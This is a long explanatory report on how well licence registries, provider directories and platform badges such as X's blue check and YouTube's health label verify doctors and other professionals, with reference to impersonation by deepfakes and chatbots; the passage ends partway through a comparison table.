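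US Representative Kevin Mullin introduced the CHATBOT Act (H.R. 7985) in March 2026. According to Alston & Bird, it would prohibit companies from implying that a chatbot holds a licence in health care, law, accounting, tax, payroll, finance or insurance. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would enforce it, and affected people could sue. It had not become law when the firm wrote about it in May. The bill's range matters because the state laws described here mostly concern health, and a chatbot can just as easily claim to be a lawyer or an accountant.

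### Consent or compulsory checks?

The American Medical Association (AMA) also wants chatbots barred from claiming to be licensed professionals, and would prefer a federal rule to a different one in each state, as one of its policy directors told Narang. Its 2026 policy framework is mainly about deepfakes of real doctors. Henry, in *Deepfake “doctors” are a problem*, sets out its seven principles for the AMA's own website:

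- Doctors have a protected right to their name, image, likeness, voice and digital replicas, and others may use them only with consent.
- The law should prohibit AI content that falsely conveys a doctor's endorsement, authorship or medical judgement and is likely to mislead patients.
- Consent must be informed, opt-in and revocable. A general clause in an employment contract or a website's terms of service is not enough.
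- AI content that depicts a doctor must carry a plain label and a digital watermark, and patients must learn that a health professional is AI-generated before they start talking to it.
- Platforms, hospitals and AI vendors share responsibility for preventing impersonation. They should remove health deepfakes quickly and keep health professionals' titles out of AI-generated content.
- Doctors need a workable way to document misuse, have the content taken down and seek legal relief, and companies must keep records that help investigators.
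- Protection should be the default, without requiring doctors to keep watch for fakes of themselves.

These principles rely on consent, labelling and removal. Neither Henry nor Narang mentions a duty on platforms to check licences, but a platform that receives a consent form or takedown request has to know whether it came from the real doctor.

Facebook seems to have banned the wrong account in the case of Tiffany Troso-Sandoval, an American oncologist. After a follower asked why she was selling supplements, she found a page that used her photographs, her credentials and a slightly altered version of her name. She writes in *Scammers stole my doctor identity on Facebook* (Troso-Sandoval, 2025) that she reported the page repeatedly, but it kept coming back. She also posted warnings, asked friends and patients to report it, and sent Meta a legal letter. Facebook then suspended her account and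 banned her permanently when she appealed, while the fake page stayed up.

Troso-Sandoval wants a federal law that would make platforms confirm doctors' licences through state medical board databases, flag unauthorised use of credentials and pay penalties if they fail to act. A licence check alone might not have saved her account, because the stolen credentials were real. Facebook would also have needed to check that the person running each page was the licence holder. To do that for every doctor on the site, it would need up-to-date board databases that its software can search automatically.

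## How do existing registries work, and how reliable are their records?

In American health care, the most authoritative licence records are the hardest for outside software to search. The federal NPI registry is the easiest to search, but a listing there does not show that someone holds a licence. Both kinds of record contain errors, some of which arise before a board or agency receives the data.

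### Doctors and nurses

A state medical board creates a doctor's record when it grants the licence, and updates it when the doctor renews or the board takes disciplinary action. The board's website is the most direct place to check, but the searcher has to know which state to try. The boards also pool their records in the Physician Data Center, a database run by their association, the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB). It covers every licensed physician in the United States and its territories, and includes disciplinary actions going back to the early 1960s.

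Some boards send their data to the centre daily and others weekly, monthly or quarterly, according to FSMB. If a board that reports quarterly suspends a doctor the day after sending its file, the suspension could take about three months to reach the national database, though it might appear on the board's own site that evening. A careful searcher would therefore use the national record to find the right state, then check the doctor's status with that state's board. The centre's profiles also leave out malpractice payments, which some boards publish.

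Members of the public can search these records by name on DocInfo, FSMB's free website. California Healthline's *Updated Online Tool Lets Consumers Look for Information on Licensing, Disciplinary Actions* describes it as covering nearly one million physicians and physician assistants. Software may not be able to search it. DocInfo's bot protection refused an automated check by The Treatment Registry on 4 October 2026, according to the registry's *Federation of State Medical Boards* page.

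Institutions have a better route, because they can query the centre directly or ask for a quote for a bulk file. FSMB's *PDC Data Files* says the file covers more than 1.2 million doctors and physician assistants, and FSMB's *Physician Data Center* says it includes each person's NPI. That identifier would help a buyer match the file to other databases. So the licence data that Tiffany Troso-Sandoval wants Facebook to check already exists in one place. Facebook could try to sign one contract with FSMB instead of dealing with some 70 boards, but FSMB markets the file to hospitals and similar organisations and might not want a social network as a customer.

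Nurses have a similar national database called Nursys, run by the National Council of State Boards of Nursing (NCSBN). It frequently updates its data directly from the boards' licensing systems, and anyone can search it for free, according to NCSBN's *Nursys QuickConfirm Video Transcript* (2018). The participating boards have agreed in writing that Nursys is their "primary source equivalent", so when an employer checks Nursys, it officially counts as checking with the board.

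Software can also use Nursys. ProviderTrust, a compliance company, connects to it directly and reports 58 participating boards in *New API Integration with Nursys*. But Parse.bot, a company that sells access to website data, notes in *nursys.com API* that not every board submits full licence status, and that each board's entry shows the date of its last submission. A program that ignored that date could treat an old record as current.

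Employers can also sign up for free alerts when a nurse's licence or disciplinary record changes. More than 16,000 institutions use them, according to NCSBN. A platform that labelled nurses' accounts would need similar alerts, because a licence could become invalid within a month of the platform granting the label.

### Why an NPI is not a licence

The National Provider Identifier (NPI) is a ten-digit number that American health care providers use for billing and records. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the largest public health insurance programmes, assigns the numbers and publishes the holders' names, specialties and practice addresses. CMS's *Data Dissemination* describes a free search site that is updated daily, and weekly and monthly files for download. Providers with active numbers cannot opt out, so the registry is useful both to people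 checking a provider's name and to people looking for one to steal. *Searching the NPPES* explains that programs can query the registry in real time for free, and some AI tools already do.

Providers, or people acting for them, enter the data, including any licence number. CMS compares the records with a list of deaths and checks postal addresses, but these checks don't establish that a doctor has a licence. Providers are supposed to report changes within 30 days, but The Tuva Project's *Provider Data*, a guide for health data analysts, points out that CMS sends no scheduled requests for updates and that there is no explicit penalty for leaving a record out of date.

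OpenSanctions, which republishes data on National Provider Identifiers (NPIs), warns that an NPI "does not ensure or validate" that its holder has a licence. A medical student can get one before qualifying. The number is permanent, according to Brown University, so a doctor who loses a licence doesn't automatically lose the NPI.

An NPI does have one built-in test. Its last digit is a check digit, which lets software catch typing errors without looking anything up. The calculation uses the Luhn algorithm, the same method that protects payment card numbers. For the number 1234567893 it works like this:

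1. Set aside the final 3 and put 80840, the prefix for American health identifiers, in front of the other nine digits. This gives 80840123456789.
2. Starting from the right, double every second digit, beginning with the 9. If the result has two digits, add them together, so that 9 becomes 18 and then 1 + 8 = 9.
3. The nine digits of the NPI have now become 2, 2, 6, 4, 1, 6, 5, 8 and 9, which add up to 43. The prefix has become 8, 0, 8, 8 and 0, which add up to 24.
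4. The total is 43 + 24 = 67. The check digit is whatever brings this to the next multiple of ten. Since 67 + 3 = 70, the final 3 is correct.

If a clerk typed 1234567894 by mistake, the total would be 71 and the software would reject it. But for any nine opening digits, exactly one of the ten possible final digits works. A random ten-digit string therefore has a one in ten chance of passing, and a forger who knows the method can produce one that passes every time.

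Passing the Luhn test, an arithmetic check on a number's digits, doesn't show that an NPI is active or even in the registry. AINPI (2026), an independent audit of a newer federal directory built partly on NPI records, tested 10.85 million entries in May 2026. Only two failed the Luhn test, but about 379,000 used numbers that CMS had deactivated, and about 86,000 others used numbers missing from the NPI registry.

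A searcher who checks only the number can be misled even when the lookup finds a match. NPIs generally begin with 1, which allows a hundred million well-formed numbers, and AINPI's figures imply that about 9.4 million different NPIs were in the directory. An invented number of that form would therefore have roughly a one in eleven chance of belonging to a real person or organisation. As with the chatbots' made-up licence numbers, the searcher should also compare the name.

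### Lawyers, brokers and doctors elsewhere

Registers outside American health care differ in who supplies their records and who can search them. The table covers registers of American lawyers and the registers kept by Britain's General Medical Council (GMC) and the Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra). It also covers BrokerCheck, run by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers.

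| Register | Who supplies the data | How often it changes | What the public sees | Can software query it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State bar registers | The state bar or court, with contact details from the lawyers | Varies by state | Usually status, admission date and public discipline | Usually only through a web search page |
| FINRA BrokerCheck | Brokerage firms, brokers and regulators | Firms generally have 30 days to report a change | Jobs, registrations, exams, customer disputes and discipline | Web search, with terms that restrict automated copying |
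| GMC register | The GMC, from doctors' applications and tribunal decisions | Daily | Registration, licence to practise, specialist status and restrictions | Paid bulk download |
| Ahpra register | Australia's national health boards and the practitioners | As Ahpra records each change | Registration type, specialty, conditions and reprimands | Paid service for organisations |

A retired doctor can stay on the British register without a licence to practise, so "registered" alone doesn't mean that the doctor may treat patients. Ahpra's register is easier to use than the American system because one search covers 16 health professions in every Australian state. BrokerCheck can show a customer's complaint before anyone has ruled on it, whereas medical boards generally keep complaints confidential while they investigate.

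### What a hospital can check and a viewer cannot

Suppose Dr A, the cardiologist from the supplement video, applies for a job at a hospital. American hospitals differ in the details, but the check runs roughly as follows:

1. Dr A lists her licences, schools, training posts and past employers, and signs a release that allows the hospital to contact them.
2. Staff confirm her licence with the state board and look for discipline in other states. They can use FSMB's centre for the second part.
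3. They confirm her degree and training with the institutions that provided them, and her cardiology certificate with the body that issued it.
4. They query the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal record of malpractice payments and disciplinary actions.
5. They search the federal list of people barred from billing Medicare and other public programmes.
6. They ask colleagues who have worked with her whether she is competent.
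7. They compare her face with an official photo identity document.
8. A committee decides what she may do at the hospital, and the hospital repeats much of the check every few years.

An anonymous viewer can look up the licence, check the federal exclusion list, and often confirm the specialty certificate. The viewer can't complete the other steps because the National Practitioner Data Bank is closed to the public, former colleagues have no reason to answer a stranger, and Dr A has not signed a release for the viewer.

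The biggest loss is the comparison with the photo document, the only step that checks whether the person is the real Dr A. An impostor using Dr A's history would do just as well on all the other steps.

### How often are provider directories wrong?

Patients often look for doctors in an insurer's directory, which lists the doctors and clinics whose care the insurer covers. These directories are not licence registries, but their accuracy is the best measured of any public records of American clinicians, and it is poor.

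Simon Haeder, Wendy Xu and colleagues had researchers pose as patients and call 5,822 psychiatrists and psychologists listed by commercial insurers in five states. More than six in ten calls reached a machine or otherwise gave no usable answer. Of the 2,252 analysable calls, 56% revealed wrong information, according to Ohio State University's *Having insurance doesn’t mean you can get a mental health appointment*. The errors were wrong or disconnected phone numbers (31%), wrong specialties (22%) and wrong network status (2%), according to Levin-Scherz (2026) in *Commercial health plans have many “ghost” mental health providers*.

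The true rate among those listings is probably higher, as Levin-Scherz points out, because callers stopped at the first error. If the phone number was wrong, they didn't ask about the specialty. But some of the listings where callers reached only voicemail might have been correct.

Directory listings for Texas specialists were somewhat more accurate. In *Assessing access to cardiologists and endocrinologists in the Texas ACA market*, callers found directory errors in 27.3% of calls about cardiologists and 25.2% of calls about endocrinologists. These are percentages of all calls, including those that failed to connect. Without the failed calls, the figure for cardiologists is about 44%, which is closer to 56%.

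*Ghost Networks* (Young, 2026) cites a 2018 federal review of directories for Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that Medicare pays for. The review found inaccuracies in 48% of listed locations, with error rates as high as 98% in the worst plans. Regulators can't necessarily rely on the lists that insurers send them either. *ACA Network Regulatory Filings Are Inaccurate, Poorly Match Provider Directories* (2025) describes a survey of 8,306 listings in Pennsylvania that found frequent errors in those filings and inconsistencies between them and the insurers' directories.

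Some entries describe the person accurately but are of no use to a patient. WUSF (2025), a Florida public radio station, describes a report in which 55% of the mental health professionals listed by Medicare Advantage plans provided no mental health care to any member of the plan that listed them.

None of the studies tested whether the listed people had licences, so these figures don't show that half of all licence checks would fail. A psychiatrist whose listed phone number is disconnected can still be licensed. Insurers also have a reason to keep long lists, since they must show that they have enough doctors, while a licensing board gains nothing from listing people who have left. Wrong specialties are the most worrying errors for checking speech online, because a platform that relied on an insurer's directory for the scope check could present someone who practises in another field as a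 psychiatrist.

### The national provider directory in 2026

Haeder would like one central directory that clinicians maintain and every insurer can use. CMS is building something close to it, the National Provider Directory, which combines NPI records, Medicare enrolment data and claims with data from industry partners, according to the software vendor Healthmonix. In autumn 2025, CMS added Medicare Advantage directory data from an outside vendor to an interim search tool, and lawmakers complained of conflicting and duplicate entries. The Becker's article *CMS plans beta launch of federal provider directory* reports that insurers were to supply the data directly in the next phase, and that CMS planned a trial launch of the broader directory later in 2026.

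By May 2026 the public could download the data, but CMS's *National Provider Directory* site warned that the files were very large and unsuited to ordinary spreadsheets. The files were also still changing a great deal. AINPI found that total records fell by 20% between the April and May releases, from 27.2 million to 21.7 million, apparently because CMS had removed duplicate locations and electronic addresses. But duplicate records for organisations increased, and the May release had 3.41 million organisation records for only about two million different organisation NPIs.

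In the May release, CMS changed the label that marks a number as an NPI. Software that searched for the old label would have missed the NPIs of 7.4 million practitioners without reporting an error. Automatic checks using that software might have started failing overnight for every doctor on a platform.

Diamond and Ence Morse (2026), reporting for the Washington Post, found the Social Security numbers of at least dozens of providers in a sample of the files. CMS said people had entered the numbers in the wrong places. AINPI still counted 41 confirmed cases in the May release, down from 46. If CMS can publish a Social Security number typed into the wrong box, it can presumably publish a false qualification in the same way.

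AINPI also matched 8,008 practitioners in the directory to the federal list of people excluded from public health programmes. A viewer would want to know about an exclusion, even though it is not the same as losing a licence, but a directory entry could easily suggest that the practitioner is in good standing.

In October 2026, CMS proposed new rules for Medicare Advantage directories, and most of the rules would take effect in 2028 (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *CMS proposes rule to clean up MA provider directories*). Medicare's plan search tool puts a green check beside a patient's doctor to show that the plan covers that doctor (Terzo, 2026, *Her 2027 Advantage Plan Will Keep Her Doctor In Network*). In a screenshot, the check could pass for an official endorsement.

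### When the source itself is wrong

Checking a certificate with the body that issued it protects against forgery, but not when that body sells certificates to people who haven't earned them. In January 2023 the US Justice Department announced charges against 25 people in Operation Nightingale, an investigation of three Florida nursing schools. The schools had sold more than 7,600 diplomas and transcripts to people who had not completed the training. The buyers used them to qualify for the national nursing exam, and about 2,400 passed.

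Each later check could then find nothing wrong. If a state board asked about a diploma, the school would say it was genuine, because the school had issued it. A hospital that asked the board would find a valid licence, and Nursys would show the same licence because it copies the boards' records.

The exam stopped about two thirds of the diploma buyers, and those who passed had shown some knowledge of nursing. But they lacked the supervised practice that a written exam can't test. The fraud was also small compared with a workforce of several million nurses. It is a good reason for boards to audit schools and correct their records quickly, but a weak reason to ignore licences, because a viewer is far more likely to come across an invented nurse than one with a bought diploma.

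More commonly, a genuine licence stays valid while a board decides what to do. In 2012 the surgeon Robert Henderson complained to the Texas Medical Board about Christopher Duntsch, a neurosurgeon who had badly injured patients and later received a life sentence for injuring one of them. Duntsch continued to operate for about a year, until the board suspended his licence in June 2013. Until then, a patient who looked him up would have found a valid licence.

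Boards can be even slower to act when the harm comes from speech. In June 2021 Sherri Tenpenny, an osteopathic doctor in Ohio, told state lawmakers that Covid-19 vaccines could make people magnetic. The state's medical board renewed her licence that autumn, suspended it in August 2023 because she had not cooperated with its investigation, and restored it the following year. For two years, a video of her making the claim would have passed the licence, holder and message checks. Updating the database faster would not have changed that, because American boards are cautious about punishing speech, partly because the constitution protects it.

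### Many registers and no common number

A viewer who wants to check an expert must first work out which register to use, which can be difficult even within one American profession. Consumer Reports lists separate boards for MDs and osteopathic doctors in Michigan and Nevada. California and Louisiana each have two nursing boards. FSMB's centre covers doctors and physician assistants, but not dentists, podiatrists or nurse practitioners.

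No single number connects these records. Each state issues its own licence numbers, so a doctor licensed in three states has three. The NPI links a clinician's records across states, but lawyers and brokers don't have one, and Britain and Australia don't use it. Nurses have a separate identifier from NCSBN, brokers have one from FINRA, and British doctors have one from the GMC. If a British doctor moves to Texas, software can match the two records using little except a name, a medical school and perhaps a date of birth, which neither register shows the public.

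Someone who loses a licence in one country may still have a clean entry in another, at least until the second regulator hears about it. Boards and regulators exchange warnings, but someone checking the registry can't tell from a clean entry whether a warning is on its way.

Other experts have no official register. For therapists, this depends on the country and the exact title. American states license psychologists and most kinds of counsellor, and Ahpra registers psychologists in Australia. In Britain, anyone may use the title "counsellor" or "psychotherapist". Professional associations there keep voluntary registers with their own entry standards, so a listing is useful evidence of training, but someone who isn't listed could be a fraud or an experienced therapist who never joined. Economists and research scientists usually don't have even a voluntary register. The best record of a cancer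 biologist's expertise may be a university staff page and a list of publications, and a medical board can't vouch for either.

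## Why did verified badges fail, and do licence-checked labels do better?

Twitter's verified badge stopped protecting people from impersonators in November 2022, when the company began selling it without confirming who the buyers were. The badge looked the same as before, so many users still believed it confirmed identity. YouTube gives its label for doctors and nurses only after a licence check, so that label is more informative. But a fake doctor can post videos without applying for it, and experiments with similar marks suggest that few viewers would notice it was missing.

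### What the blue check used to prove

A verified badge is a mark that a platform puts on an account, and its meaning depends on what the platform checked. Twitter introduced its badge in 2009, after impostors opened accounts in the names of celebrities. For the next 13 years, a white tick on a blue background meant that Twitter had confirmed who was behind an account, sometimes by contacting the person or company (European Commission, *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025*, 2025). Applicants could prove their identity with a photo of a driving licence (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, *Account Verification on Social Media*, 2023).

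Twitter's old badge was a reasonable check that a famous person's account was really theirs. It was little use for ordinary doctors, because Twitter also required an account to be "notable". Twitter relaxed this somewhat in March 2020, when it began verifying public health experts who were posting about Covid-19 and asked them to link their accounts to an email address at a recognised institution. This would have excluded most invented doctors, although it confirmed their employer rather than their licence.

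Even an accurate badge could not show who had written a post. In July 2020 hackers tricked their way into Twitter's internal tools and took over the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Apple and others. They posted requests for bitcoin from these accounts and collected more than $100,000. The badges correctly identified the accounts' owners, but none of those owners had written the posts.

### Eight dollars a month

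Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. On 9 November the company began selling the blue check through a $7.99-a-month subscription and stopped asking for proof of identity. Impersonators soon got badges for accounts in the names of Donald Trump, the basketball player LeBron James and the games company Valve.

The best-known fake used the name of Eli Lilly, an American drug company that makes insulin. Someone opened an account with the handle @EliLillyandCo, paid for a badge and tweeted that "insulin is now free". The company's real handle, @LillyPad, looked less official. Looking up Eli Lilly would not have exposed the fake, because the impostor had used a real company's name, just as the deepfake of the Auckland eye surgeon used a real doctor's name. Twitter could have discovered the impersonation by contacting the company before granting the badge, as it had done under the old system.

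Xiao and colleagues report that patients and health workers responded with hope and confusion. Twitter took about eight hours to remove the account. By then Eli Lilly's market value had fallen by billions of dollars, though the researchers caution that it is hard to tell how much of the fall the tweet caused. The tweet was also partly a joke about the price of insulin, so its writer may not have expected people to believe it.

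Twitter suspended badge sales on 11 November and resumed them a month later with new requirements: a confirmed phone number, an account at least 90 days old and a profile with no recent changes. These made impersonation slower and slightly more expensive, but none verified who the subscriber was. A Washington Post journalist got a badge for @SenatorEdMarkey, in the name of a sitting US senator, by renaming an existing account and buying a temporary phone number.

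In April 2023 Twitter also began removing the badge from people it had verified under the old rules, unless they subscribed. A real official who refused to pay could therefore lose the badge while an impostor who paid kept it.

The company, which became X that July, later added an optional identity check using government documents. Subscribers can have the blue check without it.

### What users thought the badge meant

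In January 2023, two months after the change, Xiao and colleagues surveyed a sample of 299 American adults that matched the national population in age, gender and race. They asked which of nine possible requirements an account had to meet to be verified, first in general and then on particular platforms.

| Where the account is verified | Respondents who thought it required confirmed identity | Respondents who thought it required payment |
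|---|---|---|
| In general | 87% | 8% |
| Facebook | 75% | 9% |
| TikTok | 65% | 11% |
| Twitter | 52% | 57% |

The 52% were wrong about Twitter. Many respondents knew the badge was now for sale, and at least 25 respondents must have chosen both payment and confirmed identity, since the two groups add up to more than the whole sample. They seem to have thought Twitter charged for an identity check. This was a reasonable guess, because Facebook's owner, Meta, soon began selling a badge that did require photo identification.

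When the researchers asked in an open question what a verified badge meant, 61% of respondents mentioned identity and only about 7% mentioned credibility or factual reliability.

The survey dates from a confusing period, now over, when paid and free badges looked the same in people's feeds. Most respondents failed a question meant to check that they were paying attention. The researchers blamed its wording, because the respondents' written answers were sensible, and found that failing it had little relation to how people understood Twitter's badge.

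The researchers also tracked 2.85 million accounts to see who bought badges. By January 2023, about 23,000 accounts without an old badge had bought a new one, compared with 438 accounts that had an old badge. Accounts with an old badge had little reason to pay, since Twitter had not yet taken the free badges away. The researchers then read the posts of a small random sample. The 157 paying accounts promoted a particular cryptocurrency or digital collectible significantly more often than the 149 ordinary accounts did. The researchers suggest that some promoters bought the badge because people misunderstood it. That is plausible, but promoters might also have paid for the extra visibility that came with the subscription.

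### The European Commission's fine

The European Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025 for three breaches of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. X's verified badge accounted for €45 million, according to EU Law Radar's *Commission Decision, X (formerly Twitter)*. The rest was for restricting researchers' access to data and keeping an inadequate archive of advertisements.

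The act does not require platforms to verify their users, but it prohibits them from falsely suggesting that they have, according to *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025) by UKE, Poland's communications regulator. X could have sold a subscription badge with a new design and name, but it kept the old tick. Anyone who clicked on it saw "This account is verified", or "This account has been ID verified" if the owner had also passed the optional document check. To find out what "verified" meant, a user had to click three times and read a separate help page.

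The European Commission also estimated that X's staff spent 53 to 79 seconds on each application. It assumed that each reviewer worked 40 to 60 hours a week, then divided the reviewers' total hours by the number of accounts they had reviewed. A reviewer could spot a crude copy of a famous account in about a minute, but could hardly confirm a stranger's identity.

X itself provided some of the strongest evidence. In a risk assessment, it acknowledged that some users might wrongly think it had verified subscribers' identities. It also told the Commission that it had done no research on how users understood the words "verified account". The Commission also relied on the American survey, but this part of its case is weaker. It quoted a line suggesting that older people and those with less digital experience may be more likely to misunderstand the badge, though neither correlation was statistically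 significant.

X argued that users generally knew what the badge now meant, that Twitter's old system was also flawed, and that verification mistakes are inevitable. The last two points are true, but neither justifies keeping the word "verified" after X stopped confirming identity.

In mid-2025, before the fine, X started showing users a notice about the badge's meaning, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In March 2026 it proposed further changes to the Commission, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s X to Alter Verification System in Europe, Commission Says* (2026) reports. X now calls these accounts "Premium" instead of "verified" in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). But the blue check remains, and X tells users on its help page, "Spoiler: It's business as usual." X also states clearly on that page that the check doesn't mean it has verified anyone's identity.

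The Commission accepted a compliance plan from X in July 2026, but its measures concern advertisements and researchers' data, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts X plan to comply with EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). X had already changed "verified" to "premium" by then, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026).

In *Renting credibility*, a paper for the European consumer organisation BEUC, Samyn and Rossetti (2026) write that people on X still call accounts with a blue check "verified users". They worry more that X shows paying subscribers' posts to more people, including posts from apparent investment scammers. The cheapest subscription costs $3 a month and, according to X's own list, makes replies more prominent but doesn't include the check.

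X and Musk appealed to the EU's General Court in February 2026. The court had not ruled by late September, when the US Justice Department applied to support X and the Commission said it would defend the fine (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). If X wins, it could presumably call its European subscribers "verified" again.

### Do people notice a verified name?

Web browsers are a better test than Twitter of whether an accurate mark works, because the check behind their mark was more thorough. From about 2007, companies could buy an "extended validation" website certificate. The certificate authority confirmed that the company legally existed and had requested the certificate, and the browser displayed the company's name in green beside the web address. A fake bank site would normally show no company name, so an attentive customer could spot the difference.

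In 2007, Collin Jackson and colleagues tested whether the green company name shown on legitimate sites helped people spot fraudulent ones. They asked 27 people to classify 12 websites as real or fraudulent. Some participants saw the company name, and some of those had also read a help file about the browser's security features. The name did not help people recognise either of the two main attacks in the test, a lookalike address and a picture of a browser window inside a fake page. Those who had read the help file were more likely to call both real and fake sites legitimate when the browser gave no warning.

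With only 27 participants, a modest benefit could have gone undetected. But in 2019 Christopher Thompson and colleagues at Google published a far larger experiment on people using the Chrome browser normally. They hid the company name from some users and compared their behaviour with that of users who still saw it. If people relied on the name, those who no longer saw it should have been more hesitant to enter passwords or card details, but most measures of behaviour did not change. The team also surveyed people about 14 ways a browser could show a site's name or address, and none significantly improved their understanding of whose login page they were viewing.

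Chrome and Firefox moved the company name out of the address bar later that year. By then, the researcher Ian Carroll had shown that the name could mislead even people who read it. He registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and got a valid certificate for it, so browsers showed the same name as they did for the payments company Stripe, which is registered in another state. The certificate authority had made no mistake, because both companies existed. A "licensed doctor" label that gave only a name could mislead viewers in the same way.

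### Do badges change what people believe?

Research on Twitter's old badge gives some reason to doubt that viewers would trust a labelled doctor more than an unlabelled one. In two online experiments, with 748 and 2,041 participants, Tavish Vaidya and colleagues showed people tweets from unfamiliar accounts, with or without the badge, and asked whether they would share the tweet or act on it. The badge had no significant effect on their answers. Stephanie Edgerly and Emily Vraga also found in 2019 that the badge did not significantly change how credible people found a news tweet or its source.

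These results are reassuring if the worry is that people mistake identity for truth, but less encouraging for a platform that wants its badges to guide people. A badge that doesn't make a true post more believable probably won't make unbadged fakes less believable either.

An account's name may matter more than its badge. In experiments published in 2012, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues varied features of tweets, including the author's username. They found that people were poor at judging truth from the content and relied on cues such as the name. Anyone can put "Dr" in a username, and if that persuades viewers, a small label below the video comes too late to affect whether they believe it.

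The best test of labels in everyday use involved news websites. In 2022 Kevin Aslett and colleagues published a randomised experiment in which some of the 3,337 American participants installed a browser extension that showed credibility ratings beside news links. After three weeks, they detected no change in the average participant's visits to unreliable sites. They could also rule out even small effects on belief in popular false claims about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. There were signs that the heaviest readers of unreliable news, whom such ratings are most intended to help, had switched to better sources.

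None of these experiments tested the words "licensed doctor", which convey more about competence than a blue tick does. People also have more at stake when choosing medical advice than when judging a tweet. A fair experiment would show viewers the same health videos with and without the label, include both real and fake doctors, and measure what the viewers believed a week later.

### YouTube's licence check

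YouTube has offered a licence-checked label to individual clinicians since October 2022, when it opened applications in the United States. It had previously given similar labels only to organisations such as hospitals, universities and public health departments. According to YouTube's announcement, a panel under an approved clinician's video identifies them as a licensed healthcare professional and gives context about the source.

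Individuals and smaller organisations can now apply in ten countries: Brazil, Canada, France, Germany, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The application works as follows, according to YouTube:

1. The applicant must be a licensed doctor, nurse, psychologist, marriage and family therapist or clinical social worker, though not every profession qualifies in every country.
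2. LegitScript, a private company that also certifies online pharmacies, coordinates the licence check and may work with local licensing bodies.
3. The applicant promises to follow principles for sharing health information, which call for it to be science-based, objective, transparent and accountable.
4. YouTube reviews the channel. It must focus on health, have no active penalties for breaking the site's rules, and have had more than 1,500 hours of viewing in the past year or 1.5 million views of short videos in the past 90 days.
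5. YouTube usually decides within one or two months, and reassesses approved channels periodically.

YouTube says that doctors and nurses in France must also be on the RPPS, the national register of health professionals. This is close to using a registry as a trust anchor, with LegitScript and YouTube doing the lookup for viewers.

The viewing requirement excludes many real doctors. If the average viewer watches for five minutes, 1,500 hours means 18,000 views a year, or about 50 a day. A family doctor who posts a few videos for her own patients may never reach that. The Liverpool doctor in the "thermometer leg" deepfake had no TikTok account, so even with a similar label on TikTok, viewers would have had no labelled account of his to compare with the fake.

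The label covers some of the four checks better than others. LegitScript does the licence check. The holder check requires confirming that the applicant is the person named on the licence, and YouTube's application guide doesn't explain how it does this. The obvious attack would be to apply with a real doctor's details, but the attacker would first need a successful health channel in that doctor's name.

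The message check depends on who controls the channel. An organisation can qualify if a licensed professional oversees and reviews its videos, so the person on screen doesn't have to be licensed. The scope check is the weakest because the label applies to the whole channel, so a labelled psychologist could post a video about insulin without another licence.

Search placement may help viewers more than the panel does. When someone searches for a health condition, YouTube can show a row of videos from approved sources, called a "health content shelf", among the results. Even a viewer who never reads labels is more likely to click on a real doctor's video if it appears there. But the shelf doesn't cover every condition, and it can't help someone who finds a video through recommendations or a link.

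### Fake doctors on the same site

YouTube's help pages don't give the number of channels with the label, but in August 2026 the Danish newspaper B.T. reported that Spanish fact-checkers at Maldita.es had found an international network of at least 1,000 AI-generated doctor profiles on YouTube. The profiles had posted about 100,000 videos in 30 languages (Hartung, 2026, *Advarer om falske læger på YouTube*). A "Dr Richard Ben" claimed that people could eliminate all traces of cancer within 24 hours, and a "Dr Laura Mendoza" promised that eating a piece of fruit every day would keep Alzheimer's away.

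Some of the profiles addressed Danish patients under names such as Sofie Larsen and Emma Poulsen. The missing label wouldn't have helped a Danish viewer tell them from real doctors. Denmark isn't one of the ten countries where individual clinicians can apply for the label, so a real Danish doctor's channel would usually not have one either.

The label is available in South Korea, yet more of the country's most-viewed videos on elderly health featured fake experts than real ones. A platform can therefore run a licence check and still have a serious problem with fake doctors. There might have been even more fakes without the label, so this doesn't show that it has no effect.

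Part of the problem is that few real doctors have the label, so a missing label is weak evidence that a channel is fake. Suppose a site has 1,000 channels run by real doctors and 1,000 run by fake ones, and never labels a fake by mistake. If 10% of the real doctors have the label, 900 real doctors and 1,000 fakes don't. An unlabelled channel then has a 53% chance of being fake, barely above the 50% chance for any channel on the site. If 90% of the real doctors have the label, only 100 don't, and the chance rises to 91%.

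A label that few doctors have can reassure viewers about those doctors, but viewers can infer almost nothing about the doctors who lack it. YouTube could make the label more useful by dropping the viewing requirement and accepting clinicians from more countries. It could also require a licence whenever a channel presents someone as a doctor, so that viewers no longer had to notice a missing label. YouTube would then have to decide what to do about comedians in white coats, retired doctors and people with PhDs.

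### LinkedIn and Bluesky

LinkedIn checks identity and employment separately. To verify identity, a member shows a government document to an outside company, such as CLEAR in the United States, which compares it with the member's face. To verify employment, LinkedIn can send a code to the member's work email address. The profile shows which checks the member has passed, which is clearer than the single word "verified".

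Neither check confirms that Dr A has a licence. Passing both with a hospital email address is indirect evidence that she does, much like a hospital staff badge. The evidence is weaker if she works in the hospital's accounts department and calls herself a doctor, or if she has left the hospital since LinkedIn sent the code.

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, lets people use a web domain as their username. The domain's owner publishes a short record in its settings that points to the account, and Bluesky's software checks for it, so only someone who controls a hospital's domain can set up a username ending in it. Anyone can repeat the lookup, and Bluesky's staff don't have to judge whether the person is notable. But an impostor can buy a domain that merely sounds medical, so the viewer has to recognise the real one.

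In April 2025 Bluesky added its own blue check and let selected organisations, which it calls trusted verifiers, give checks to other accounts. The New York Times was one of the first and can verify its own journalists. Users can tap the check to see who granted it.

A medical board could play the same role for doctors. It already knows who is licensed, and it could withdraw the check the day it suspended someone. It would still have to confirm that each account belonged to the doctor who claimed it, which boards don't do when they maintain an ordinary registry.

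The table compares these marks with the four checks a viewer needs.

| Mark | Licence check | Holder check | Message check | Scope check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's badge before November 2022 | No | Yes, mainly for notable accounts | No | No |
| X's blue check | No | No, unless the owner also passes the optional identity check | No | No |
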